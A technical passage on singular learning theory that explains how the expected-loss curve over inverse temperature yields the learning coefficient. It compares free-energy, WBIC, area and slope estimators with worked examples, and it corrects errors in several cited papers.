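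$$\int_a^b \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,d\beta = \lambda\log\frac{b}{a}$$

to the free energy. Only the ratio $b/a$ matters. Each factor of ten adds $2.3\lambda$, whether it runs from 0.1 to 1 or from 0.00001 to 0.0001. Integrating from $1/n$ to 1 gives $\lambda\log n$, the complexity term in Watanabe's expansion. The other two terms that grow with $n$ come out too. The constant height $nL_n(w_0)$ has area $nL_n(w_0)$, and the multiplicity correction has area

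$$-\int_{e/n}^1 \frac{m-1}{\beta\log n\beta}\,d\beta = -(m-1)\log\log n.$$

(The lower limit is $e/n$ because the approximation fails when $n\beta$ is close to 1, and moving the limit by a constant factor changes the result only by a bounded amount.)

A logarithmic axis makes this easier to see. If we plot $\beta\,(E_\beta[nL_n] - nL_n(w_0))$ against $\log\beta$, the area under the curve stays the same and its middle is nearly flat at height $\lambda$. With a million observations, the flat part covers almost six factors of ten. An evenly spaced ladder of eleven temperatures has no points between 0 and 0.1, a gap that contains about five of them. The ladder $(i/10)^5$ has six points in that gap, which is why it did so much better in the normal example, even with only 100 observations.

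### Three ranges of the curve

The $\lambda/\beta$ law cannot hold all the way down to $\beta = 0$, where it would give an infinite area. When $\beta$ is well below $1/n$, the likelihood factor $e^{-n\beta K}$ is close to 1 for typical parameters, so the power posterior is nearly the prior. The excess loss then stays near its prior mean, $nE_0[K]$, and the curve has a plateau. The plateau meets the $\lambda/\beta$ curve where the two heights agree, at

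$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{nE_0[K]}.$$

So the boundary is near $1/n$ if the prior mean of $K$ is close to $\lambda$, but a vague prior moves it far below that. In the normal example with 100 observations, the boundary is at 0.01 with prior variance 1 and at 0.0001 with prior variance 100. The wider prior therefore extends the $\lambda/\beta$ range by two factors of ten. Each factor adds $\frac12\log 10$, about 1.15, to the area, which accounts for the rise in free energy from 2.3 to 4.6. The plateau adds little. With prior variance 1, the area to the left of 0.01 is $\frac12\log2$, about 0.35.

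Priors with an infinite mean loss, such as the Cauchy prior in the earlier example, produce no plateau.

The excess loss is close to $\lambda/\beta$ over the long middle range of $\beta$ above the plateau. This range ends as $\beta$ gets close to 1, because the power posterior is then so concentrated that random differences between $L_n$ and $L$ matter.

The table gives the ranges for a model with $m = 1$ and a prior mean of $K$ of order 1.

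| Range of $\beta$ | Excess loss | Contribution to the free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $1/n$ | $nE_0[K]$, set by the prior | Bounded |
| Between $1/n$ and 1 | $\lambda/\beta$ | $\lambda\log n$ |
| Near 1 | $\lambda/\beta$ plus noise of similar size | Bounded |

### How noise in the data changes the curve

After Hironaka's change of variables, $K$ is locally a product of even powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, or $u^{2k}$ for short. Watanabe shows that the excess loss on the actual data is then

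$$n\bigl(L_n - L_n(w_0)\bigr) = n\,u^{2k} - \sqrt n\,u^k\,\xi_n(u),$$

where $\xi_n(u)$ is a random function of $u$ with mean 0, approximately Gaussian for large $n$. The first term is $nK$, which under the power posterior is typically about $1/\beta$. The second is of the order of its square root, $1/\sqrt\beta$. Relative to the first term, then, the noise has size $\sqrt\beta$: it is a tenth as large at $\beta = 0.01$ and about equally large at $\beta = 1$.

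Two small models show what this does to the curve. In both, the true distribution of the data is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $z$ be $\sqrt n$ times the sample mean, so that $z$ is standard normal.

The first model is regular and says that $x$ is normal with mean $w$ and variance 1. Its excess loss is $\frac12nw^2 - \sqrt n\,zw$. With a wide prior, completing the square gives a mean excess loss of

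$$\frac{1}{2\beta} - \frac{z^2}{2}.$$

The noise lowers the whole curve by the same amount and doesn't affect its slope. (The excess loss can be negative, because the sample mean fits the data better than the true mean does.)

The second model is singular and says that $x$ is normal with mean $w^2$ and variance 1, with a uniform prior on $w$ between $-1$ and 1. Now $K = \frac12w^4$, so $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m = 1$, and the excess loss is $\frac12nw^4 - \sqrt n\,zw^2$. For small $\beta$ in the middle range the mean excess loss is approximately

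$$\frac{1}{4\beta} - 0.24\,\frac{z}{\sqrt\beta}.$$

The noise now changes the slope as well. If the sample mean is positive, the model can fit it with $w^2 > 0$, which lowers the loss. If the sample mean is negative, the model has no way to follow it. These are the mean excess losses for a million observations:

| $\beta$ | $\lambda/\beta$ | If $z = -1$ | If $z = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 250 | 257.4 | 242.3 |
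| $1/\log n \approx 0.072$ | 3.45 | 4.22 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

### Watanabe's theorem for β near 1/log n

Watanabe proved a general version of this result for inverse temperatures of the form $\beta = \beta_0/\log n$, with $\beta_0$ a positive constant. As $n$ grows, such a $\beta$ tends to 0, so the relative noise fades, but it stays far above $1/n$. His Theorem 4 has the same conditions as the free-energy expansion, and it states that

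$$E_\beta[nL_n] - nL_n(w_0) = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}}\;U_n + O_p(1).$$

The random variable $U_n$ has mean 0 over data sets and tends to a Gaussian. Its variance is below 1 if the model contains the true distribution. The multiplicity correction is at most $(m-1)/\beta_0$ here in the limit, so the bounded last term absorbs it.

The proof first discards distant parameters. For any $r < 1/2$, those with $K \ge n^{-r}$ add less than about $e^{-\sqrt n}$ to the integrals, so only the geometry near the optimum counts. Set $t = n\beta K$. At a given $t$ the integrand is proportional to

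$$t^{\lambda-1}\,e^{-t}\,e^{\sqrt{\beta t}\,\xi},$$

and since $\beta$ is small, the last factor is approximately $1 + \sqrt{\beta t}\,\xi$. The 1 leads to the gamma integrals that give $\lambda/\beta$. The other part gives the random term, which is proportional to the average of the noise over the optimal parameters that dominate the integral.

Relative to $\lambda/\beta$, the random term is $U_n\sqrt{\beta_0/(2\lambda\log n)}$, which vanishes very slowly as $n$ grows. In the $w^2$ model $U_n$ is about $-0.68z$, so at $\beta_0 = 1$ the standard deviation of the random term is 26% of $\lambda/\beta$ with a million observations and 18% with a trillion. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the relative size of the term more than a larger $n$ does. With $\lambda = 24$ and a million observations, the standard deviation is at most about 4% of $\lambda/\beta$.

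In many models $U_n$ is exactly 0. The noise enters through $u^k$, while $K$ depends on $u^{2k}$. If a coordinate has an odd exponent $k_j$, flipping its sign reverses the noise term without changing $K$, so the contributions from the two signs cancel. Watanabe says a model has odd parity if, in every coordinate patch that determines $\lambda$ and $m$, at least one of the coordinates responsible for $\lambda$ has an odd exponent and the prior covers both sides of zero along it. Odd parity implies $U_n = 0$.

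Regular models have odd parity if the best parameter is an interior point where the prior is positive. So does $K = u^2v^2$ with a prior that covers a neighbourhood of the origin, because both exponents are 1. The $w^2$ model has $k = 2$ and no cancellation. Watanabe's own example of even parity is a small neural network with

$$K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4,$$

for which $\lambda = 3/4$ and $m = 1$. So even parity can arise in an ordinary network with three parameters.

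The random term affects the area under the expected-loss curve much less than it affects a single point on the curve. At $\beta = 1/\log n$, its size grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. But $1/\sqrt\beta$ has a finite integral from 0 to 1, so the term's contribution to the free energy stays bounded, at about $U_n\sqrt{2\lambda}$. Full thermodynamic integration therefore avoids an error built into the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which uses the curve only at that single temperature.

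### The singular fluctuation at a fixed temperature

If $\beta$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the noise never becomes negligible. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, shows that the mean excess loss, averaged over data sets, tends to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} - \nu(\beta).$$

Here $\nu(\beta)$ is the singular fluctuation, which is

$$\nu(\beta) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\beta}{2}\,E\left[\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_\beta\bigl(\log p(x_i|w)\bigr)\right],$$

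where $E$ averages over data sets. It takes the posterior variance of each observation's log-likelihood separately and then adds them up.

The singular fluctuation measures how much the power posterior fits the noise in its own data. On fresh data the sign of $\nu(\beta)$ reverses, and $n$ times the mean of $L(w) - L(w_0)$ tends to $\lambda/\beta + \nu(\beta)$. This exceeds the training-data value by $2\nu(\beta)$, and the two values sum to $2\lambda/\beta$. Watanabe proves that this sum holds for each large data set, not only on average. In the regular example the training and fresh-data values are $1/(2\beta) - z^2/2$ and $1/(2\beta) + z^2/2$, so $z$ cancels when they are added. Someone running simulations with a known true distribution could use the sum to find $\lambda$ without the noise, but with real data the fresh-data value is unknown.

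In a regular model that contains the true distribution, $\lambda$ and $\nu(\beta)$ both equal $d/2$ at every $\beta$. The mean excess loss at the ordinary posterior ($\beta = 1$) is therefore 0, whereas the $\lambda/\beta$ law gives $d/2$. (The first normal example had an excess loss of 0.5 there because its sample mean happened to be 0.) In singular models, $\nu$ generally differs from the constant $\lambda$ and changes with $\beta$. For the $w^2$ model, numerical integration gives a $\nu$ that rises from 0.136 at small $\beta$ to 0.173 at $\beta = 1$, so the mean excess loss there is 0.077.

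Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, connect this fixed-temperature result to Theorem 4. For a single data set they write the excess loss as

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} - \frac12\,\Xi_n(\beta),$$

up to an error that vanishes as $n$ grows. The random variable $\Xi_n(\beta)$ has a mean that tends to $2\nu(\beta)$. At $\beta = 1/\log n$, they show, $-\frac12\Xi_n$ is the same as Watanabe's random term $U_n\sqrt{\lambda(\log n)/2}$ up to a bounded amount. They also note that neither $\Xi_n$ nor $U_n$ can be computed from the data and the model, so this does not provide a correction for the noise.

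### Is the singular fluctuation the curvature of the free energy?

The singular fluctuation $\nu$ does not in general equal the curvature of the free energy with respect to $\beta$, although *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026) claims that the two are exactly equal. If they were, $\nu$ could be read off the slope of the expected-loss curve at $\beta = 1$.

The size of the curvature at $\beta = 1$ is $-F''(1) = \mathrm{Var}_1(nL_n)$. To find its average over data sets, take minus the derivative of $\lambda/\beta - \nu(\beta)$, which is $\lambda/\beta^2 + \nu'(\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$ this is

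$$\lambda + \nu'(1).$$

Imai (2019) states this relation in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* and credits it to Watanabe (2010), *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, $\nu$ is constant and equal to $\lambda$, so the curvature equals $\nu(1)$. In other cases, there is no reason to expect the two to be equal.

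Plummer's proof goes wrong where it equates the sum of the variances of the individual log-likelihoods with the variance of their sum. That would be valid if the log-likelihoods were uncorrelated under the posterior, but they all depend on the same $w$. In the regular normal model, moving $w$ away from the sample mean raises the log-likelihoods of observations on one side and lowers those on the other. To first order these changes cancel in the total, leaving only a smaller quadratic change. The sum of the variances tends to 1, while the variance of the sum is $1/2$. The formula as printed sets $\nu$ equal to half the curvature, so it fails even for this regular model, giving $1/4$ when $\nu$ is $1/2$.

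Dropping the factor of one half repairs this case but not others. Suppose the true variance is 4 and the model still assumes 1. The model is regular but doesn't contain the true distribution. For such models Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives

$$\nu = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$$

at every $\beta$, where $I$ is the average outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself at the best parameter and $J$ is the Hessian of the expected loss. Here $I = 4$ and $J = 1$, so $\nu = 2$. The curvature is still $1/2$, because the spread of the data does not affect how the loss varies around the sample mean. The singular $w^2$ model gives a third comparison, this time with the true distribution inside the model.

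| Model's mean and variance | True mean and variance | $\lambda$ | $\nu(1)$ | Average curvature $\lambda + \nu'(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $w$ and 1 | 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| $w^2$ and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.173 | 0.277 |

In all three rows the curvature is close or equal to $\lambda$. In Imai's simulations of a two-component normal mixture with $\lambda = 0.75$, the variance of $nL_n$ at $\beta = 1$ averaged 0.786 over 1,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each. This is also close to $\lambda$, so $\nu'(1)$ appears to be small in that model. The individual values had a standard deviation of 0.27, however, because the curvature from a single data set still contains the noise.

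Plummer's experiments estimate the sum of separate variances at several temperatures and compare it with other features of the posterior, such as how much the occupancy of a mixture component varies. They don't test the claimed equality. In the middle range of $\beta$, the analogy with specific heat works for the learning coefficient instead. Physicists define specific heat as $\beta^2$ times the variance of the energy, which is approximately $\lambda$ in that range.

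A second paper repeats the interpretation in weaker terms and adds a sign error. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, prints the expansion of the log marginal likelihood with $+\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$. Both signs should be reversed:

$$\log Z(1) = -nL_n(w_0) - \lambda\log n + (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

With the printed signs, a larger learning coefficient would raise the marginal likelihood, and model comparison would reward complexity.

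### An exact example with multiplicity 2

The multiplicity correction is inversely proportional to $\log n\beta$, so it shrinks much more slowly than most finite-sample errors. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) works out a noiseless case where the size of the correction is known exactly. The excess loss is $K = u^2v^2$, and the prior is a Gaussian centred at the origin with standard deviation $h$ in each direction. People who estimate local learning coefficients use a similar Gaussian to keep the sampler near a chosen parameter.

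Write $t = n\beta$. Integrating $e^{-tu^2v^2}$ over $v$ first leaves

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,h}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-u^2/2h^2}}{\sqrt{1+2th^2u^2}}\,du = \frac{e^s\,\mathcal K_0(s)}{2\sqrt\pi\,h^2\sqrt t}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{8th^4},$$

where $\mathcal K_0$ is a modified Bessel function and has nothing to do with the loss gap $K$. Multiplying the derivative of $-\log Z$ in $t$ by $t$ gives $\beta$ times the mean excess loss:

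$$t\,E[K] = \frac12 + s\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal K_1(s)}{\mathcal K_0(s)}\right).$$

When $s$ is small, this is approximately

$$\frac12 - \frac1A, \qquad A = \log(16th^4) - 0.577.$$

The limit is $\lambda = 1/2$, as it should be, and $1/A$ is the multiplicity correction. The general formula had $\log n\beta$ in place of $A$. The two differ by a constant that depends on the prior, which makes no difference in the limit but a visible one in practice. At $t = 10^4$ and $h = 2$, $A$ is 14.2 and $\beta$ times the mean excess loss is 0.43, whereas $\frac12 - 1/\log t$ would be 0.39. (A uniform prior on the square from $-1$ to 1 gives the same form with $A = \log t + 1.96$.)

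The exact result depends on $t$ and $h$ only through $th^4$:

| $th^4$ | $\beta$ × mean excess loss | $\frac12 - 1/A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.354 | 0.353 |
| 10,000 | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| 160,000 ($t = 10^4$, $h = 2$) | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| $10^9$ | 0.456 | 0.456 |

To reach 0.49, which is within 2% of this model's limiting value, $A$ must be 100, which requires $th^4$ to be about $3\times10^{42}$. With $h = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, that is about $2\times10^{41}$ observations, too many for any realistic experiment.

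The result depends strongly on the prior's width $h$. At $t = 10^4$, shrinking $h$ from 2 to 0.1 lowers the result from 0.43 to 0.18, because the narrower Gaussian cuts off most of the cross $uv = 0$, whose arms produce the extra logarithm. The position of the centre matters much less when $h$ is large. Cai's simulations used a Gaussian centred at $(0.2, 0.2)$ with $h = 2$, for which numerical integration gives 0.4296.

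The variance has a slightly larger correction. For small $s$, $\beta^2$ times the variance of the excess loss is approximately

$$\frac12 - \frac1A - \frac1{A^2},$$

which is 0.4245 at $t = 10^4$ and $h = 2$. A perfect sampler would therefore give two different answers, 0.43 from the mean and 0.42 from the variance, and neither would be $\lambda$. Anyone who uses this model to test a sampler should compare the output with these values. Comparing it with 0.5 would make an accurate sampler look about 15% too low.

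## How is the learning coefficient estimated from the curve, and how accurate are the estimates?

We can estimate the learning coefficient $\lambda$ from the area under the expected-loss curve, from the curve's height at one inverse temperature, or from its slope. We have to measure the area and the height from the lowest attainable loss, $nL_n(w_0)$, which is unknown for real data. The slope does not depend on that loss, and estimates based on it are usually more accurate.

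### Dividing the free energy by log n

The free-energy expansion suggests an obvious estimate:

$$\frac{F - nL_n(w_0)}{\log n} = \lambda - (m-1)\frac{\log\log n}{\log n} + \frac{C}{\log n}.$$

Here $C$ is the bounded term of the expansion, which depends on the prior and on the noise in the data. It is usually unknown, and dividing by $\log n$ barely shrinks it.

In the earlier example with one normal mean, 100 observations, a sample mean of 0 and prior variance 1, the estimate is $2.308/4.605 = 0.501$. This is close to $\lambda = 1/2$ only because $C$ is almost 0. With prior variance $v$, $C$ is about $\frac12\log v$. For $v = 100$ and the same 100 observations, the estimate is 1.000, twice the correct value. It falls to 0.667 with a million observations and to 0.55 with $10^{20}$.

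Noise adds to the error. If the data are sampled from a normal distribution with mean 0, the sample mean is not exactly 0, so the model fits part of the noise. This lowers $F - nL_n(w_0)$ by about $1/2$ on average, and the average estimate with $v = 1$ is then 0.39.

Multiplicity makes the estimate even less accurate. For the noiseless example $K = u^2v^2$, with a uniform prior on the square and a million observations, the estimate is 0.36, although $\lambda$ is again $1/2$. The $\log\log n$ term lowers the estimate by 0.19, and the constant offsets a little of that.

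### The area between two inverse temperatures

The constant $C$ contributes equally to $F(a)$ and $F(b)$ if both $a$ and $b$ lie in the range where the $\lambda/\beta$ law holds. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{\log(b/a)}\int_a^b \bigl(E_\beta[nL_n] - nL_n(w_0)\bigr)\,d\beta.$$

A temperature ladder already provides the averages needed to compute this estimate. For the normal example with $v = 100$, the area under the curve from $\beta = 0.1$ to $1$ gives 0.500, whereas the full free energy gave 1.000. With $v = 1$, the plateau near the prior extends to about $\beta = 0.01$ and still slightly affects the curve at $0.1$, so the estimate is 0.481. For $K = u^2v^2$, the estimate is 0.43 because the multiplicity correction does not cancel.

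The lowest attainable loss is the remaining difficulty. If our value for $nL_n(w_0)$ is too low by $\delta$, the estimate is too high by

$$\delta\,\frac{b-a}{\log(b/a)}.$$

This is $0.39\,\delta$ between inverse temperatures of 0.1 and 1 but only $0.039\,\delta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so smaller inverse temperatures are better as long as they are outside the plateau.

A natural substitute for $nL_n(w_0)$ is $nL_n(\hat w)$, the lowest loss on the actual data. The substitution helps in a regular model. If the model contains the true distribution, $nL_n(\hat w)$ is on average $d/2$ lower than $nL_n(w_0)$, and noise lowers the curve by the same amount. In the normal example with a wide prior, the curve lies exactly $1/(2\beta)$ above $nL_n(\hat w)$ for any sample mean. Watanabe warns against the substitution for singular models, where the gap between the two losses depends on the maximum of a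 Gaussian process over the optimal parameters and can be much larger than $d/2$.

### Fitting the free energy against log n

Changing the sample size has much the same effect as changing $\beta$, since both change $n\beta$. So we can also compute $F - nL_n(w_0)$ at several sample sizes and fit a straight line against $\log n$. The slope is $\lambda$ and the intercept is the constant. Each sample size needs a complete free-energy calculation, so this takes a lot of computation unless $F$ has a closed form.

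Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, studies a case where it does. The model is a linear regression with $d$ coefficients whose design matrix has rank $r$, so that $d - r$ directions in parameter space have no effect on the predictions. The prior and the noise are Gaussian. The complexity part of the free energy is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(1 + \alpha s_i),$$

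where $\alpha$ is the prior variance divided by the noise variance and the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of the design matrix's Gram matrix. Of these eigenvalues, $r$ grow in proportion to $n$ and contribute $\frac12\log n$ each. The others are 0 and contribute nothing, so $\lambda = r/2$.

Rao simulates data with $d = 6$ at sample sizes of 50, 100, 200, 400 and above, subtracts the loss at the best fit, and compares the exact result with $\lambda\log n$. Adding $\lambda$ back to the reported slopes gives 0.51, 1.03, 1.51, 2.03, 2.56 and 3.07 for ranks 1 to 6, against exact values of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The agreement is good, but the problem is easy because the flat directions are straight lines that never cross, so $m = 1$, and the model is regular in the other directions. In another of Rao's runs, with a regular model, the slope was off by 0.20.

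Two formulas in Rao's paper need correcting. In the proposition about BIC, the approximation to the log marginal likelihood exceeds the exact value by $\frac{d-r}{2}\log n$. The sign should be negative, which is consistent with Rao's own fits, where the slope of the difference at rank 1 is $-2.50$. The estimator is also misprinted, as minus one half of the slope of $\log Z$ against $\log n$. The factor of one half would turn $\lambda$ into $\lambda/2$. More seriously, the formula omits the subtraction of the data fit, which grows in proportion to $n$. With noise of variance 1, going from 200 to 400 observations adds about 284 to $F$, a slope of about 409 against $\log n$, which would obscure a $\lambda$ of 0.5 or 3.

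Rao also discusses a "dictionary" model, which represents each observation as a random combination of fixed vectors. Integrating out the random coefficients leaves no unknown parameters, so the evidence contains no $\log n$ penalty and the model does not test the slope.

### WBIC and its temperature

WBIC estimates the free energy $F$ by the height of the curve at a single point. The curve always falls and its average height between 0 and 1 is $F$, so it starts above $F$, ends below it, and equals $F$ at exactly one point, the optimal inverse temperature $\beta^*$.

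To find $\beta^*$ for large $n$, set the height of the curve equal to the free energy, keeping only the leading terms:

$$nL_n(w_0) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n.$$

Both unknowns, $nL_n(w_0)$ and $\lambda$, cancel, leaving $\beta = 1/\log n$. Therefore $\beta^*\log n$ tends to 1 in every model the theory covers, and Watanabe can choose the temperature without knowing the true distribution. WBIC is the expected loss at that temperature, so estimating it requires only one Markov chain, whereas thermodynamic integration requires chains at many temperatures.

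The relative difference between $\beta^*$ and $1/\log n$ is random. To leading order it is $U_n/\sqrt{2\lambda\log n}$, with the same $U_n$ as in Watanabe's theorem for the curve near $1/\log n$. The error of WBIC as an estimate of the free energy is

$$\text{WBIC} - F = U_n\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\log n}{2}} + (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

The first term has order $\sqrt{\log n}$ and vanishes for models with odd parity. The second vanishes when $m = 1$. Regular models have neither term, but the bounded term can still be large, mainly because of the prior.

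The normal example shows how. Its curve equals $F$ at

$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{\log(1+nv)} - \frac{1}{nv}.$$

With 100 observations, this $\beta$ is 0.207 for prior variance 1 and 0.108 for prior variance 100, while WBIC uses 0.217 for both. Without the constant $nL_n(0)$, the free energy rises from 2.31 to 4.61 when the prior is widened, but WBIC rises only from 2.20 to 2.30. At $\beta = 1/\log n$ the data already determine the height of the curve, so WBIC does not include the area that a wider prior adds at smaller $\beta$.

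This insensitivity is an advantage for estimating $\lambda$. Dividing WBIC's excess loss by $\log n$ gives 0.478 for the narrow prior and 0.500 for the wide one, while the free energy gave 0.501 and 1.000. WBIC can therefore estimate $\lambda$ well even when it estimates $F$ poorly, if the baseline is right.

### How close does WBIC come to the free energy?

Friel and colleagues compare WBIC with power posteriors, first under ideal conditions where the exact $\beta^*$ is known and the integration spreads its samples over $\beta$ in the best possible way. For the normal model, a single chain at $\beta^*$ gives an estimate with lower variance than the full integration for every sample size and prior they try, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The integration has higher variance because it has to include the region near the prior, where the losses vary enormously.

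In practice $\beta^*$ is unknown, and using $1/\log n$ in its place introduces a bias. The comparison on real data uses the two pine regressions (42 observations) and the two logistic regressions for diabetes (532 observations) from the harmonic-mean comparison. All values below are free energies. The reference values are exact for the pine data and come from Laplace's method for the diabetes data.

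| Data and prior | Model | Reference | WBIC | Power posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, wide prior | 1 | 310.13 | 308.34 | not reported |
| Pine, wide prior | 2 | 301.70 | 299.84 | not reported |
| Pine, narrow prior | 1 | 327.23 | 331.04 | 327.23 |
| Pine, narrow prior | 2 | 324.93 | 329.54 | 324.93 |
| Diabetes, wide prior | 1 | 257.26 | 251.49 | 260.91 |
| Diabetes, wide prior | 2 | 259.89 | 253.49 | 264.06 |

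With wide priors WBIC is too low, as the normal example predicts. (Friel and colleagues call this overestimation because they report log marginal likelihoods.) For the first pine model, $1/\log n$ is 0.267 while $\beta^*$ is about 0.19. With the narrow pine prior, WBIC is too high. Power posteriors are nearly exact on the pine data but too high by about 4 on the diabetes data. The trapezoidal rule errs in the same direction on a convex curve.

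Errors that are similar for two models partly cancel in a Bayes factor. On the pine data with the wide prior, WBIC gave an average Bayes factor of 4,469, against an exact value of 4,554. On the diabetes data, WBIC gave 9.3 and power posteriors gave 23.8, against a benchmark of 14.0, and WBIC took less than a tenth as long as power posteriors.

Friel and colleagues recommend WBIC for use with unit-information priors, which carry about as much information as one observation. This works well in the normal model, as the case $v = 1$ above suggests. Their evidence from the diabetes data is weaker than it looks, because the prior has too little spread to test the method. Every method except the harmonic mean gives free energies within 0.3 of 244.34 and 242.96, but the prior as printed is centred at the best fit, and its variance is more than 2,000 times smaller than the posterior's would be without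 it. Almost all parameters that such a prior allows have the same loss, so the curve is nearly flat and any temperature gives the right answer.

They also simulated 50 data sets from a mixture of three normal distributions, at sample sizes of 50 and 1,000. WBIC again tended to give lower free energy estimates than power posteriors with 40 temperatures.

### Imai's correction to WBIC

Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, traces part of the bias to the singular fluctuation $\nu$. Averaged over data sets, the curve lies $\lambda/\beta - \nu(\beta)$ above $nL_n(w_0)$, so WBIC lies about $\nu$ below $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$. To correct for this, Imai estimates $\nu$ from the same draws and adds it to WBIC.

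In the tests this helped. For a mixture of two normal components fitted to data from a single normal distribution, the average free energies over 1,000 simulations were:

| Observations | Monte Carlo reference | WBIC | Corrected WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74.32 | 73.36 | 73.90 |
| 200 | 288.84 | 287.81 | 288.40 |

On the pine data, the correction reduced the error from 2.04 to 0.03 for one model and from 2.38 to 0.87 for the other.

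The correction does not always bring WBIC closer to the free energy. It makes WBIC an unbiased estimate of $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$, but the free energy differs from that by a bounded term, which comes partly from the same noise. In the normal example with prior variance 1 and 100 observations, WBIC is too low by 0.11 on average over data sets, and the correction makes it too high by 0.37. With prior variance 100, the correction reduces the error from 2.30 to 1.80. The correction therefore helps when a wide prior has made WBIC too low, but it does not remove the prior's effect.

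### The slope of the curve and Imai's variance estimator

The slope in $\beta$ is minus the variance of the total loss. If we plot the curve against the temperature $1/\beta$ instead, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}E_\beta[nL_n] = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n).$$

This identity is exact. Under the $\lambda/\beta$ law the plot is a straight line with slope $\lambda$ and intercept $nL_n(w_0)$, so the slope gives $\lambda$ whatever the intercept is. Imai therefore proposes the estimator

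$$\hat\lambda = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

It uses the same single chain as WBIC and no estimate of the lowest loss.

Imai shows that the estimator converges to $\lambda$, with a random error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. The proof differentiates Watanabe's expansion of the curve, the risky step that the gamma approximation avoids. Differentiation also halves the random term. At $\beta = 1/\log n$ the error is

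$$\frac{U_n}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2\log n}},$$

which is half the random error of the estimate from WBIC's height. The singular fluctuation has even less effect. It lowers the height estimate by $\nu/\log n$ but changes the slope only by $\beta^2\nu'(\beta)$, which is close to 0 at such a small $\beta$.

The following values come from exact curves without noise or sampling error, so they isolate the error due to finite $n$. The correct value is 0.5 in every case.

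| Estimate | Normal mean, $n=100$, $v=1$ | Normal mean, $n=100$, $v=100$ | $K=u^2v^2$, $n=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy divided by $\log n$ | 0.501 | 1.000 | 0.359 |
| Area from $\beta = 0.1$ to 1 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.431 |
| Height at $1/\log n$ | 0.478 | 0.500 | 0.424 |
| Slope at $1/\log n$ | 0.457 | 0.500 | 0.418 |

The slope has an advantage when the data are noisy and the lowest loss is unknown. Without noise, it has no advantage and is slightly more sensitive to the plateau and to multiplicity.

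Watanabe had earlier proposed dividing the difference between the curve's heights at two inverse temperatures by the difference in $1/\beta$, which is the finite-difference form of Imai's variance estimator. If the two temperatures are close together, the sampling error is large relative to the difference in height. For $\lambda = 0.75$, the gamma approximation implies that Watanabe's method needs about 17,000 independent draws at each of the inverse temperatures $1/\log n$ and $1.1/\log n$ to reach a standard error of 0.1, while Imai's needs about 560 in total.

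### Tests against known learning coefficients

Watanabe tested the two-temperature slope on reduced-rank regression, which predicts six outputs from six inputs through a product of two matrices. The true product had rank 3, and the inner dimension of the model ranged from 1 to 6. For each of 100 data sets of 500 observations, Watanabe ran a Metropolis chain at $\beta_1 = 1/\log n$, discarded the first 50,000 steps and kept 2,000 draws, one every 100 steps. To get averages at $\beta_2 = 1.5/\log n$ without running a second chain, Watanabe weighted each draw by $e^{-(\beta_2-\beta_1)nL_n(w)}$.

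The true loss is also known because this was a simulation. For the models that contain the true distribution, we can therefore calculate the height estimate from Watanabe's average WBIC values.

| Inner dimension | $m$ | Exact $\lambda$ | Slope estimate (standard deviation) | Height estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.50 (0.19) | |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 9.93 (0.32) | |
| 3 | 1 | 13.5 | 13.44 (0.47) | 11.4 |
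| 4 | 2 | 15 | 14.69 (0.60) | 12.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 15.74 (0.66) | 13.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 17 | 16.53 (0.88) | 14.1 |

The slope estimates are all within 3% of the exact values. The height estimates use the true $nL_n(w_0)$ but are still 15 to 17% too low because of the singular fluctuation. At inner dimension 3, the singular fluctuation is 13.5, the same as $\lambda$, so the expected height estimate is $13.5 - 13.5/\log 500 = 11.3$. Measuring from the best fit to the data instead would raise the height estimate at inner dimension 3 to about 13.6, but that substitution is unsafe for larger inner dimensions.

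The slope estimates for inner dimensions 4 to 6 are also too low, by about 4 to 5 standard errors of the 100-run averages. Watanabe attributes this to the lower-order terms, including the $\log\log n$ term where $m = 2$. Multiplicity cannot fully explain it, since the estimate for dimension 5, where $m = 1$, is still too low by 0.26.

WBIC worked well for its intended purpose in this experiment, where it was lowest for the correct inner dimension, 3, in all 100 data sets.

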